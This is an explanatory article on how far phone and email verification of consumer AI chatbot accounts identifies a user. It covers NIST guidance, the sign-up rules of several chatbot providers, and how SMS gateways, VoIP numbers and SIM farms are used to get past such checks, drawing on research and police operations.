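# Phone and Email Verification of Consumer AI Accounts, and How Far It Identifies the User

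## What does a phone or email check prove about a user?

Companies that run consumer AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, may ask a new user to confirm an email address, a mobile number or both. They usually send a one-time code by text message, messaging app or email, which the user enters to show that they can read messages sent to that address or number. An account confirmed with a code sent to a phone number is a phone-verified account.

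A returned code shows that someone could read messages sent to that phone number or email address, but not who that person was. Calling the account "verified" therefore overstates what the check proves. This matters most when an account turns up in a fraud or hacking case and investigators attempt attribution, which means linking activity on the account to a particular person or organisation with a stated degree of confidence.

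### How a one-time code works

The user enters a phone number or email address in a sign-up form in a browser or app. The service generates a random code with an expiry time and sends it through a second channel, which may be the phone network, a messaging app or email. The user then types the code into the form. If it matches and has not expired, the service marks the number or address as confirmed and stores that result with the account. Some services send a link for the user to click instead of a code.

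The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, publishes detailed rules for such codes. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) require at least six random decimal digits. A code sent by text or voice call must expire within ten minutes, and one sent by email within 24 hours. Each code can be used only once.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so one blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and ten guesses have a one-in-100,000 chance. That is safe only if the service limits the number of guesses. For login codes, NIST therefore requires a cap on consecutive failures whenever the secret is shorter than 64 bits (six digits amount to about 20), and requesting a new code must not reset the count.

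Once guessing is ruled out, a successful check supports only the inference that someone could read messages sent to the phone number or email address between when the service sent the code and when it came back, and that the code then reached whoever was filling in the form.

The person who receives a verification code and the person who enters it may be different people. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that a typed code has no technical tie to the session in which it is entered, so an impostor website can collect a code from its victim and relay it to the real service. NIST's concern there is phishing, where an attacker deceives the recipient, but relaying a code works the same way when the recipient is willing. If a friend reads the code to the user over the phone, the service records the same thing as if the user had read it from their own screen.

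The result can also become outdated, because the service checks only once and the account stays marked "confirmed" after the user changes numbers or loses access to the mailbox.

### Four things a service may want

A company that adds a check to its sign-up form may be after any of four things:

- a reachable contact, so that it can send notices and help with a lost password;
- a limit on how many accounts one person can hold;
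- a known legal identity, meaning a real name that belongs to the user;
- proof of who is typing now.

Suppose Maria has a mobile contract in her name. Her nineteen-year-old son, Leo, already has a chatbot account under his own number and has used up its free allowance for the day. He opens a second account with his mother's number, and she reads him the verification code. Nobody has hacked anything or lied, though the service's terms may restrict second accounts.

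The service now has a reachable contact. A text to that number will arrive, although Maria will be the one to read it.

The service does not have a working limit on accounts per person, because Leo has two. If it allows one account per number, its rule has shut out Maria. Such a cap limits accounts per number, but one person can have several numbers and several people can share one. NIST regards sharing as normal. It gives the example of a family phone that receives codes for several people, and advises public-facing services not to stop several users from registering the same device. Services may still cap the total per device to prevent large-scale fraud. That is a sensible compromise, but a cap high enough for a household will also let one person open a few extra accounts.

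The service also doesn't know anyone's legal identity. It has a phone number and possibly a name Leo typed into the form, but NIST calls such details a "claimed identity", and entering the code didn't verify it. The phone company might be able to supply a name, depending on its records and on legal process, but in this case the name would be Maria's.

A code entered at sign-up does not show who is using the account later. If Leo signs up and leaves his account open on a laptop, his sister can use it an hour later to get help with her homework.

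A phone or email check leaves three aims unmet, and each needs its own tool. To catch duplicate enrolments, Temoshok and colleagues recommend device fingerprinting, which builds an identifier from a device's hardware and software characteristics. They also permit a biometric search of everyone already enrolled, to find applicants who have already enrolled under another name. Establishing a legal identity requires identity proofing. Evidence of who is typing requires authentication, in which the user proves at each login that they control something already bound to the account, such as a password or a security key. Even strong authentication covers only the moment of login, so the service has to trust that the same person is typing for the rest of the session.

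### Identity proofing in the NIST guidelines

Identity proofing means establishing that a claimed real-world identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it. NIST's current rules for it are in the fourth revision of its Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63-4, which replaced a 2017 edition. NIST writes them for US federal agencies and the providers that enrol users on their behalf. Private companies, including chatbot companies, may follow them voluntarily. The rules are a useful standard for comparison here because they set out how much a phone or email code proves and under what conditions.

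Temoshok and colleagues divide identity proofing into three steps. In resolution, the provider collects enough information to single out one person among everyone it serves. In validation, it checks that the evidence is genuine and the details are accurate, using a source such as a state motor vehicle department. In verification, it confirms that the applicant is the rightful owner of that evidence. A one-time code can help only with verification, after the provider has already linked a name to the phone number.

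The guidelines set out three identity assurance levels (IALs) and, below them, a category with no proofing at all:

| Level | What the provider establishes |
|---|---|
| No identity proofing | No link to a specific real-life person; the provider may confirm some details for its own business reasons |
| IAL1 | The claimed identity exists, with some assurance that the applicant is associated with it |
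| IAL2 | As IAL1, with more evidence and stricter checks that the applicant owns it |
| IAL3 | As IAL2, with a trained agent at an on-site session and at least one biometric, such as a face image or fingerprint |

A chatbot account verified only by a confirmed email address or phone number belongs in the top row. In the introduction to its guidelines, NIST accepts anonymous and pseudonymous accounts wherever a service doesn't need to be confident of a person's real-life identity.

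Yet the same text message can count towards IAL1 or IAL2 if other checks accompany it. At IAL1 the applicant must supply a set of personal details, including a government identifier such as a Social Security or driver's licence number, and the provider must check all of them against authoritative or credible sources. The applicant must also present one piece of evidence. A mobile phone account qualifies as "fair" evidence, the lowest grade that Temoshok and colleagues accept, if the carrier followed formal procedures when it opened the account and the account carries the holder's name. The provider then confirms with the carrier, or with another source that can see the carrier's data, that the account exists and that the details match. The provider sends the code only after these checks, and its return shows that the applicant controls the phone on the named person's account.

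A chatbot company's check uses the same kind of code, but without the government identifier, the name or the query to the carrier. Those earlier steps gave the code its value as evidence of identity.

IAL1 would not necessarily stop Leo either. With his mother's details and her help, he could pass as Maria. If he did this without her knowledge, NIST's safeguard is a notice sent to a confirmed address, explaining how to dispute the enrolment. The notice protects Maria only if she reads it herself.

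NIST gives email a smaller role than the phone. A code sent to a mailbox confirms that the applicant has access to it "for the purposes of future communications". Codes sent by post or phone can also verify identity at the two lower levels, but NIST does not give email codes this role. For logins, NIST forbids using email as a separate authentication channel, because a password alone may open the mailbox, someone may intercept the message in transit, or an attacker may reroute it by tampering with the internet's address system. The ban does not cover codes that only confirm an email address, because NIST does not regard those as authentication.

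NIST allows codes sent over the telephone network at login, but they are the only method it classes as "restricted". An organisation that uses them must accept that the risk will probably grow, offer users at least one unrestricted alternative, tell them about the dangers, and keep a plan for when NIST withdraws its permission. The restriction covers logins, so it does not forbid a text message at sign-up, but the same weaknesses apply there. NIST exempts the phone network from the encryption it requires of other second channels, and it advises services to check whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM card or carrier before they send a code.

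For enrolment, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* similarly recommends checking whether the number has recently moved to a new user or device, and how long the phone subscription or email account has existed without major changes. A number that has been on the same contract for eight years is better evidence than one activated this morning, although a user can pass a code check with either.

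### The chain from account to person

Attribution through a phone or email check has to pass along a chain:

account → number or address → carrier or mail provider → subscriber record → person → person at the keyboard

The chatbot company can see the account and the phone number or email address that someone confirmed for it. That number or address can be traced to a carrier or mail provider, which may hold a subscriber record, its record of the customer to whom it assigned the number or account. The subscriber record may name a person, but the name may be wrong. Even if it is right, the carrier's or mail provider's records don't show whether that person typed the messages in question.

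In the kitchen example, the phone number and carrier are real, and the carrier's record accurately links the number to Maria. But an investigator who stopped there would identify the wrong member of the family.

People who want to stay hidden try to break the chain earlier. These terms describe the main ways it fails and one common reason people break it.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VoIP number | A phone number that works over the internet and has no tie to a SIM card |
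| Virtual number | A number whose messages someone reads through a website or software, whether a VoIP service or a remote SIM card lies behind it |
| Public SMS gateway | A website that shows the messages arriving at shared phone numbers to anyone who visits |
| SIM farm | A bank of many SIM cards or phones under remote control, often for receiving one-time codes in bulk |
| Verification-for-hire market | Sellers who receive a one-time code on a number they control and pass it to a paying customer |
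| Disposable email address | A mailbox for brief use, usually without registration |
| Email alias | An extra address that delivers to an existing mailbox and may hide the main address |
| Number recycling | A carrier's reassignment of a given-up phone number to a new customer |
| Ban evasion | Opening or using another account after a service has closed the first |

Unlike the rest, number recycling involves no intent to deceive. Someone signs up honestly and gives up the number a year later, and the carrier reassigns it to a stranger. The chatbot account still shows the old number, so if the carrier is asked who has that number now, it will name the stranger. Any request for records therefore has to specify the date the user entered the verification code.

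Each link in the chain also adds doubt. As an illustration, if each of the five links were 90 per cent reliable and failed independently, the chance that all five held would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. Real links do not fail independently, since a user who rents a number from a stranger breaks the connection to the right person even if the carrier's records are accurate. A confirmed number or address alone can identify the user no more reliably than the weakest link. An investigator rarely has to rely on this chain alone, however, because payment details, network addresses and the content of the conversations can each point to a person by another route.

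## What do chatbot services ask for at sign-up?

An investigator can trace a chatbot account through a phone number only if the service asked for one, and the largest companies differ on this. Anthropic has the strictest rule. According to a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, every new Claude user must enter a phone number and the six-digit code sent to it by text message.

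OpenAI asks for less. According to a November 2026 copy of its *What does phone verification look like?*, the company does not generally require phone verification to open an account or use ChatGPT. Developers must verify a number before creating their first API key, a secret code that lets their own software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI may also ask people to verify a number when they use Codex, its coding tool, in the ChatGPT desktop app.

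Google and Microsoft connect their chatbots to accounts that many people already have. Signing in to Gemini requires a Google Account, according to Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps*. Google "sometimes" requires a phone check before someone creates such an account or signs in, according to its undated help page *Verify your account*. Microsoft accepts a Microsoft account, an Apple ID or a Google Account for Copilot, though the Windows app works only with a Microsoft account. Microsoft's October 2026 instructions mention no phone check for Copilot itself, so any check happens when the user opens the underlying account.

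Meta AI, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral set rules of their own, which may differ from those of these four companies.

| Service | Phone check | Accounts per number | Use without an account | Stated purpose of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (June to November 2026) | Not generally at sign-up; required for a first API key, possible for Codex | Three verifications per number | Web access from April 2024; phone calls from the US and Canada | No general purpose stated; refuses some types of number because of fraud and abuse |
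| Claude (November 2026) | Every new user | Three | No | To prevent spam and abuse |
| Gemini (undated) | Sometimes, for the Google Account | A limit, but Google gives no figure | Some features on the web | To confirm a real person and stop spammers |
| Copilot (August to October 2026) | None mentioned for Copilot itself | None mentioned | No, except Copilot Search answers in Bing | None stated |

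### When ChatGPT required a number from everyone

ChatGPT's sign-up used to resemble Claude's. According to Digital Trends' *Here's why ChatGPT requires a phone number to use*, an article from the time of Italy's temporary ban on the chatbot in 2023, a new user clicked a link in an email, gave a name and birth date, and then had to supply a phone number. In August of that year, Android Authority's *Why does ChatGPT ask for a phone number?* said that opening an account required a phone number and that this was unlikely to change soon.

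When OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account in April 2024, gHacks' *ChatGPT no longer requires an account to use* noted that creating one still required both an email address and a phone number.

OpenAI has since dropped the requirement, but its help pages don't give the date or the reason. A July 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Phone only signups* refers to "the older days when phone verification was required at signup". It also mentions a system update "targeted for 2025", which suggests that OpenAI wrote the text in 2025 or earlier. If OpenAI wrote both remarks at about the same time, the requirement ended between April 2024 and the end of 2025.

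A September 2026 copy of OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that phone verification is "no longer required" for new accounts or for using ChatGPT. By November, the company had changed this to "not generally required" and added the exception for Codex.

Users had met that exception months earlier. By June 2026, the user clown_yanxi had asked on OpenAI's developer forum whether the policy had changed, in a thread titled *Why does the Codex app now require a phone number during login?* One person who replied had searched OpenAI's documentation and found no direct answer. By August, in *ChatGPT Team Workspace*, the user Si_L had described a company whose staff signed in to ChatGPT on the web with codes from their work email but could not get past the phone check in the desktop app. Someone whose role at OpenAI, if any, is unclear replied that small-business customers had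 to verify a phone "as an additional security measure". These are only forum posts, but they suggest that a company may ask for a number before its help pages mention it.

Because of this history, the sign-up details available to an investigator can depend on when a ChatGPT account was opened. Someone who signed up in 2023 had to confirm a phone number, while someone who signed up in late 2026 may have given only an email address or signed in through another company's account.

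### Which numbers the companies accept

OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse landlines and VoIP (internet phone) numbers, including Google Voice numbers. Anthropic also refuses numbers that people create in apps and any other number that cannot receive texts. OpenAI also refuses premium numbers, which charge callers a higher rate. It explains in *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP* (October 2026 copy) that all the types it refuses are "often associated with higher instances of fraud or abuse".

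Google is more lenient about landlines. It lets users give a home phone number if they choose to receive the code by voice call, although it also says that verification requires a mobile device.

OpenAI sends verification codes only by text message or, in twelve countries including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Turkey, by WhatsApp, not by email or voice call. Codex users cannot substitute an email code or an authenticator app, which generates login codes on the user's own device. These could help protect an existing account but would not give OpenAI a mobile number.

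Anthropic also accepts phone numbers only from places where it offers Claude, and it requires users to be physically in one of those places. Verifying a phone number can confirm only the first condition, because the country code shows which country the number belongs to, and the user may be travelling or living elsewhere. Anthropic would need other evidence, such as a network address, to judge where the user is.

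### How many accounts one number can verify

Anthropic lets users verify at most three Claude accounts with one phone number. Someone who reaches the limit can use a different number, or log in to one of the three accounts and ask Anthropic's support team to unlink the number, which frees it to verify another account. The limit therefore applies to accounts that share a number at the same time, and one number could verify more than three over several years.

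The limit of three appears in copies of the page from August and November 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic said that the error users see when a number has reached its limit meant "there's another Claude account in our system" verified with that number. This implies a limit of one account per number. Anthropic may have raised the limit between May and August, or corrected a description that was already wrong.

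The difference matters to someone like Leo, the teenager who borrowed his mother's number to get a second account. If the limit is one account per number, he needs a second number, and his mother's works only if she hasn't already used it for Claude. He could open both accounts with his own number if the limit were three.

OpenAI also allows the same phone number to be used three times, according to a June 2026 copy of its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. The limit applies to the check that a developer passes before creating a first API key. Someone with three OpenAI accounts can use the same number for the first key on each, but would need another number for a fourth account.

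Limiting how often a phone number can be used can shut out legitimate customers. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *Unable to use API, phone number reached max uses*, a user who had changed jobs could not create a key on a new, paid work account. The user had already used their personal mobile number for a private account and for accounts at previous employers, and quoted an OpenAI rule that deleted accounts still counted towards the limit of three.

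Google also limits how many accounts a number can create and how often it can be used for verification, but publishes neither limit. When a number reaches a limit, Google suggests trying one that belongs to a friend or family member, which is what Leo did. OpenAI instead advises people whose number is rejected to try another mobile number "you control".

A shared number can help with attribution, even though it cannot single out one user. If one account turns up in a fraud case, the company can look for others that use the same number, and those may contain a real name or a payment card.

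### ChatGPT accounts with a phone number and no email address

Some new ChatGPT users can sign up with a phone number alone, which replaces the email address as their main contact. In July 2026, OpenAI offered this option mostly in thirteen countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, India and Japan, and had no plans to add others.

A user who signs up without an email address must verify one before upgrading to a paid plan such as Plus or Pro. They must also link one before turning on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. If they forget their password, OpenAI resets it by text message, but only on a device that has logged in to the account before. This restriction should make it harder for someone else who gets hold of the phone number to take over the account.

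Earlier uses of a number can block this kind of sign-up. OpenAI explains its rules through seven example scenarios, and most of them fit the pattern that a number can open a phone-only account if nobody has used it for phone verification before. For example, a developer who has opened three accounts with email addresses and never verified a phone number can use hers to open a fourth. If she has verified her number on any of the three to get an API key, OpenAI will not let her open another account with it. She could still use it to get first keys on her other two accounts, because those fall under the limit of three.

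OpenAI normally removes a user's phone number 30 days after they permanently delete their ChatGPT account, and they can then use the number to sign up again. It makes an exception for accounts it disabled for breaking its terms or policies. Without this exception, a banned user could delete their account and sign up with the same number a month later.

In one scenario that does not fit the pattern, OpenAI says a user who verified the same number on two accounts and deleted one of them can open a new account with the number after 30 days. Yet the number is still verified on the remaining account, which in another scenario is enough to block it permanently. The answer repeats, word for word, most of what OpenAI tells a user who had a single phone-only account and deleted it, so it may be a drafting mistake. OpenAI also acknowledges that someone may see a "too many signups" error because a stranger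 used the number earlier, which can happen when a carrier recycles it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets users change the phone number on an account. OpenAI states this for both ChatGPT and its API in *How to change the phone number associated with your account*, and Anthropic advises people to verify with a number they will keep long term. An account may therefore still show a number its user gave up years ago.

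### Using a chatbot without an account

Some services let people chat without signing up, which leaves no confirmed phone number or email address to trace. OpenAI introduced this for ChatGPT in April 2024, explaining in *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) that it wanted to reach people who were curious about AI but did not want to set up an account.

OpenAI gave people without an account a more restricted service. It blocked their prompts and the answers in a wider range of categories, and offered saved chats, voice conversations and custom instructions only to account holders. gHacks reported that people without an account could not generate images either.

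OpenAI also offers ChatGPT by telephone. Callers in the United States and Canada can use it free for 30 minutes a month without an account, according to OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*. OpenAI has to recognise returning callers to enforce that limit, presumably by their phone numbers. If so, a caller with no account may be easier to trace by phone number than someone who signed up with only an email address. OpenAI ended a similar service on WhatsApp in January 2026.

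In March 2025, Google began letting people use Gemini's basic features on the web without a Google Account, as Android Authority's *Google quietly adds a low-commitment way to use Gemini* (2025) reported. They still had to sign in to use the advanced models. According to Android Central's *You can finally use Gemini without a Google account*, the change did not extend to the mobile apps, and chat history and file uploads were among the features limited or missing for signed-out users.

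Microsoft, by contrast, will require all Copilot users to log in, according to an August 2026 statement by Krishna Madhavan, a product manager at Microsoft AI. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Forcing Copilot Users To Login But Not For Copilot Search Answers* (2026) published his statement and confirmed that people could still read Copilot's answers in Bing search results without signing in. Microsoft had let people use Copilot without an account since May 2023, according to gHacks, and its training page *Navigating Copilot* describes a limited version that needs no Microsoft account.

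### What the companies say the check is for

None of the four companies describes its phone check as a way to learn a user's legal identity. Anthropic says its check is meant to prevent spam and abuse, and that it uses the number only for account verification. Google wants to "confirm you're a real person" and to stop spammers. It is trying to tell people from automated sign-ups, so it does not matter which person reads the code. Google can therefore recommend a friend's number without defeating the check.

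OpenAI gives no general reason for checking a number before the first API key. Its explanation for refusing certain types of number points to fraud and abuse, and the limit of three fits that aim. Android Authority suggested in 2023 that OpenAI wanted to keep out bots and stop people from getting around usage limits with extra accounts. In the forum thread about API keys, one participant claimed that the check enforced US export rules by showing where users were. OpenAI's help pages do not mention this purpose, and a phone number would be weak evidence of location.

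OpenAI does not seem to be trying to limit each person to one account. In October 2026 it began letting people stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts at once in its mobile apps and switch between them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Anthropic's limit of three also lets a person keep separate work and private accounts. Limits like these can slow down someone who wants hundreds of accounts, if each new phone number takes money or effort to obtain.

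## How do virtual and rented numbers get past a phone check?

A limit of three accounts per phone number stops only people who cannot easily get another number. Anyone who has reached the limit can use a virtual number, and if the verification code arrives there, the chatbot company treats it like any other confirmed number.

Virtual and rented numbers come from three main sources. The table lists the sources from easiest to hardest for the company to detect.

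| Source | Who controls the number | Who can read the code | What the company can see | Can the company refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public SMS gateway | The gateway's operator | Anyone who visits the site | The number on a public website, and sometimes a VoIP provider behind it | Yes, if its list of such numbers is up to date |
| VoIP or business-messaging number | Whoever rents it | The renter and anyone they pass the code to | A provider of internet or business numbers | Usually, by checking the type of number |
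| SIM card in a SIM farm | The farm's operator | The operator and the paying customer | An ordinary mobile carrier | Rarely from the number alone |

Some gateway operators rent VoIP lines, while others put SIM cards from several carriers into racks. A company that checks number types may therefore recognise one gateway number as VoIP but mistake another for an ordinary mobile number.

### Public SMS gateways

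Most public SMS gateways are free and need no registration, although some charge to show the latest messages. Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023) give the fullest description of these gateways in *Your Code is 0000*, based on monitoring 29 of them for about a year.

People who use a gateway don't control the number. If one visitor opens an account with it, another may later be able to request a new code, read it on the same page and take over the account. Gateways are therefore a poor choice for an account someone wants to keep, but the risk matters less for one they need only briefly. Some users just want privacy, for example on a dating site.

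An investigator who asks the phone company about a gateway number will find the gateway's operator or the firm that supplied the line, not the chatbot user. The next step would be to check the website's visitor logs, if the operator kept any.

Gateways publish their numbers, so a chatbot company can collect them and refuse them at sign-up. Moreno and colleagues propose such blocklists as future work, but a list would quickly go out of date. In their data, half of the numbers were active for less than 18 days. When the team repeated its search for gateways after 18 months, it found 18 new ones and no longer found 14 of the original 29. A list that keeps old entries can also block an innocent customer who later receives one of the numbers.

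Limits on accounts per number work fairly well against gateways, because strangers sharing a number use up its allowance. Most services in the study allowed only one account per number, so users had a reason to register as soon as a new number appeared. For many services, the median time between a number appearing and its first message was under 24 hours. Someone trying to open a Claude account with a popular gateway number might find that three other people had already used up its allowance.

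### A year of messages in *Your Code is 0000*

Moreno and colleagues found gateways by searching a ranking of the three million most popular websites for addresses containing words such as "sms" and "verify", and then by searching Google. They discarded dead sites, copies and sites that only republished messages from elsewhere. From April 2021, a program visited the remaining gateways and saved the messages on display, which any visitor could see. It returned more often to gateways where messages disappeared quickly. The team removed duplicates by comparing the recipient, sender, time and text.

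In just under 12 months they gathered 70.95 million messages to 17,141 numbers, with dialling codes from 57 countries. They used keywords to identify which of 212 well-known services had sent each message. In a manual check of 4,000 messages, this method was right 99.1 per cent of the time. The 212 services accounted for 46 million messages, or 65 per cent of the total. Uber sent the most. Among the ten biggest senders, Facebook reached the largest share of numbers, at 77 per cent. Banks, government agencies and Britain's National Health Service were also among the senders.

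Nearly 80 per cent of the messages contained a one-time code, a single-use link or both. The team concluded that people mostly used the numbers to create accounts. This is plausible, but services also send codes when someone logs in or recovers a password, so we cannot infer from this share how many new accounts people opened.

An earlier study by Reaves and colleagues (2018) found codes in 67.6 per cent of messages. That figure did not count links separately, so it is best compared with the 77 to 78 per cent of messages in the later study that contained a code. On that basis, the share rose by about ten percentage points.

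The number of messages rose far more. The 2018 study collected about 32,000 a month (900,000 over 28 months), while the later one collected almost six million a month. But much of this increase may come from wider monitoring. The earlier team's first study, in 2016, covered only 400 numbers, so the two totals don't measure how much the use of gateways grew.

Moreno and colleagues also found that many gateways carried banners for people who sell phone-verified accounts, and suggested that some gateways and sellers were affiliated or belonged to the same organisation. The banners alone are weak evidence of common ownership, since a gateway could just be selling advertising space.

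Another sign of bulk use was that some numbers received more than 72 account-related messages a day from a single service for over 100 days, which suggests automation. The explanation was more innocent for two Indian streaming services, because gateways offered few Indian numbers and many people had to share them.

Like Leo, other users seem to have wanted more of a free service. For example, an Indian online teaching company offered new customers one free class, and 92.5 per cent of its roughly 15,000 messages were about creating or verifying an account.

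People had also used more than 6,000 of the gateway numbers (36 per cent) to register with at least one of three services that provide a second phone number, including Google Voice. Researchers call this phone chaining. The user starts with a number whose messages anyone can read and ends up with a private one. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Google Voice numbers, so a chain that ends with one should fail at their sign-up pages.

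The team finished collecting messages in April 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study contains no direct evidence about chatbot accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has more recent data, from July 2024 to July 2025, but it tracks sellers of paid verifications instead of free gateways. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that researchers identified 17 sellers and recorded the prices and stock of the largest for more than 500 platforms. They found millions of verifications for sale for the United States and the United Kingdom alone.

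### VoIP numbers and number-type lookup

A VoIP number is private to whoever rents it, so no stranger can read the code or use up the allowance. Renters can take and drop numbers at any time, by hand or through software, and the provider can then rent a dropped number to someone else. Business-messaging companies supply similar numbers in bulk to firms that need to text or call their customers.

Chatbot companies can often recognise these numbers by their provider. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge research, says that numbers from business-messaging companies and from firms that connect internet-enabled devices are cheap and easy to buy by the thousand. But they often carry metadata identifying the provider, and many platforms now block them.

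In a number-type lookup, the service checks a database for the number's carrier and type, such as mobile, landline or VoIP, before sending a code. If the service does not accept that type, it can refuse the number. This is a likely way for OpenAI and Anthropic to enforce their rules against VoIP numbers.

A lookup gives details about the phone line but cannot show who is using it or why. A service that relies on the lookup will reject an honest customer whose only number is internet-based, and accept a fraudster with a prepaid mobile. The result may also be out of date if the number has recently moved to another carrier.

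The greater weakness is that sellers can switch to ordinary SIM cards. Dek says that a physical SIM or an eSIM, its software equivalent, from a conventional carrier is "much harder to distinguish from a normal consumer's number". The difference between virtual and physical SIMs also explained much of the gap in success rates between two sellers the University of Cambridge team tested.

### SIM farms

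A SIM farm's customer never touches the card that receives the code and may be in another country. One card can serve customers of hundreds of platforms, according to Dek, so the operator can recover the card's cost many times over.

The chatbot company sees a valid number from an ordinary mobile carrier, so it has no reason to refuse it until the number reaches the account limit or someone misuses one of the accounts registered with it. Mobile carriers also find SIM farms hard to recognise. The GSMA, the trade association for mobile operators, warns that traffic from hundreds or thousands of SIM cards can look legitimate to ordinary fraud filters.

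Carriers can see where a SIM card connects to the network, which chatbot companies can't. The Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* describes how police in Lithuania noticed unusually high prepaid SIM activity around certain mobile masts. The signals led officers to three main sites, but they struggled to find the equipment inside large commercial buildings. They suspect that the organisers travelled around Europe buying cards from different carriers, and that the cards probably helped to create fake accounts on platforms including Google and WhatsApp. The GSMA is working with Virginia Tech, a US university, on better ways to detect SIM farms.

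Some farms sell internet connections as well as phone numbers. In April 2026 the security company Infrawatch reported 94 locations in 17 countries where racks of phones and modems gave paying customers access to mobile networks. According to Help Net Security's *A single platform powers SIM farm proxy networks across 17 countries*, the company traced them through 87 control panels for ProxySmart, software from Belarus. At least 24 businesses sold access through 35 carriers, and Infrawatch believed the overwhelming majority of the farms were in the United States.

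These farms mainly provide proxies, which make a customer's internet traffic appear to come from somebody else's connection. The traffic reaches a website from a mobile carrier's network address in, say, Texas. Blocking that address could cut off ordinary subscribers, because carriers assign the same address to many customers at once. The software can also get a new address by putting a phone into airplane mode for three seconds.

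This makes a network address weaker evidence of whether a user is in a country where Anthropic offers Claude. Help Net Security reports that a Russia-based business with links to US farms advertised its American phones as a way to use leading AI services. The advertisement suggests that someone saw a market, but it does not show how many people bought access or whether it worked.

ProxySmart rejects the label "SIM farm". It told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Researchers Uncover ProxySmart Software Powering 90+ SIM Farms*, that its product only manages internet traffic and cannot originate text messages, and that customers use it for legitimate work such as checking advertisements and testing apps. But Help Net Security says ProxySmart's phone app can send and receive texts. The 94 locations are therefore good evidence of a large business in mobile connections, but not a count of places that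 sell verification codes.

### Police raids in Europe and the United States

The clearest case of a farm that sold account verification is the one shut down in SIMCARTEL, a European police operation of October 2025. Officers seized 1,200 SIM boxes, which hold the cards, 40,000 SIM cards and five servers, according to the Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru, kas izmantota tiešsaistes krāpšanās*. The service had offered numbers from more than 80 countries for registering anonymously with over 160 online services.

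Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) confirms the operation and reports seven arrests. Europol, the EU's police agency, also took part. In a statement that CyberScoop quoted, it said the fake accounts had hidden the perpetrators' "true identity and location".

Latvian police estimate that the service helped to create about 50 million accounts. If each of the 40,000 seized cards had been used to open one account on each of 160 services, the total would be only 6.4 million, about an eighth of the estimate. The operators may have replaced their cards regularly or opened several accounts per number on the same service, but the police did not explain their calculation. They had identified at least 3,200 fraud victims, with losses of nearly €5 million, and stressed that the suspects remained innocent until proven guilty.

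US authorities have seized more cards but reported few criminal arrests. From 22 June to 10 July 2026, Homeland Security Investigations, part of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, carried out Operation Signal Break against SIM farms in six states. The agency's statement, which appears in HSToday's *ICE HSI Dismantles ‘SIM Farms’ in Nationwide Cyber Fraud Crackdown*, gives totals for all its work since 2024:

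- more than 500,000 SIM cards and 1,900 SIM boxes seized;
- 68 farms disrupted in 15 states;
- one criminal arrest and 11 administrative arrests.

The agency described farms that sent scam texts and routed fraudulent calls. It did not say how many also received verification codes, so the figure of half a million cards does not measure the market for fake accounts.

Officials can also exaggerate when describing these farms. When the US Secret Service announced that it had found 300 SIM boxes and 100,000 SIM cards around New York, Commsrisk called the discovery significant in *US Secret Service Finds 300 Simboxes in New York*, but accused the agency's director of overstating the danger to the country's phone networks.

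### The UK ban

Police can act against a SIM farm more easily if owning one is itself a crime. In TechRadar's *SIM-Farm-as-a-Service*, Infrawatch's chief executive, Lloyd Davies, blamed the lack of enforcement partly on the law, saying that the United Kingdom was the only country to have outlawed SIM farms.

The previous British government included a ban on SIM farms in a bill in the 2023–24 session of Parliament, and the present government announced its own version in April 2025. The ban became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government had said that the ban would take effect six months after Royal Assent, which would be 29 October 2026. However, the Act leaves most starting dates to later regulations, and in July DWF still listed the SIM farm measures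 among those not yet in force. The same month, the Home Office published guidance for police and the public, *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026).

The Home Office's *HO IA 1010 Measures Impacting on Business* describes the offences of possessing and supplying a SIM farm, with exceptions for people who have a good reason or have carried out adequate checks. Courts in England and Wales can fine offenders any amount, while in Scotland and Northern Ireland the penalty is £5,000.

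A narrow definition of "SIM farm" could limit the UK ban's effect on verification sellers. ISPreview's *UK Government Confirms Europe-first Ban on SIM Farms* (2025) describes a SIM farm as a device that can use five or more SIM cards and send texts or make calls in large numbers. A rack of fifty ordinary phones might hold fifty cards without any one device fitting this description. The farms that Infrawatch found used phones and USB modems.

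The trade body Mobile UK raised a similar objection while Parliament was considering the bill. It warned, based on data from one carrier, that single-SIM devices had become the most common tools for sending spam texts. It wanted the definition to include eSIMs and software that did the same job (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate*, 2025). The government had proposed a power to extend the offence to other devices in an earlier consultation response, *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud*, and that power could deal with this problem later.

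### Supply after the crackdowns

There is little evidence so far that raids or bans have made numbers scarce worldwide. The best documented change followed a Russian law against registering accounts for third parties. By September 2025, sellers had stopped offering verifications with Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge, but sellers operating from Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

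The Cambridge team's published figures end in July 2025, three months before the SIMCARTEL raid, so they do not measure its effect on supply. Infrawatch found its 94 farm locations six months after the raid. Most were in the United States, where federal agents had been seizing equipment since 2024. This suggests operators could still obtain cards and hardware in large quantities, although those farms may have sold more internet access than codes.

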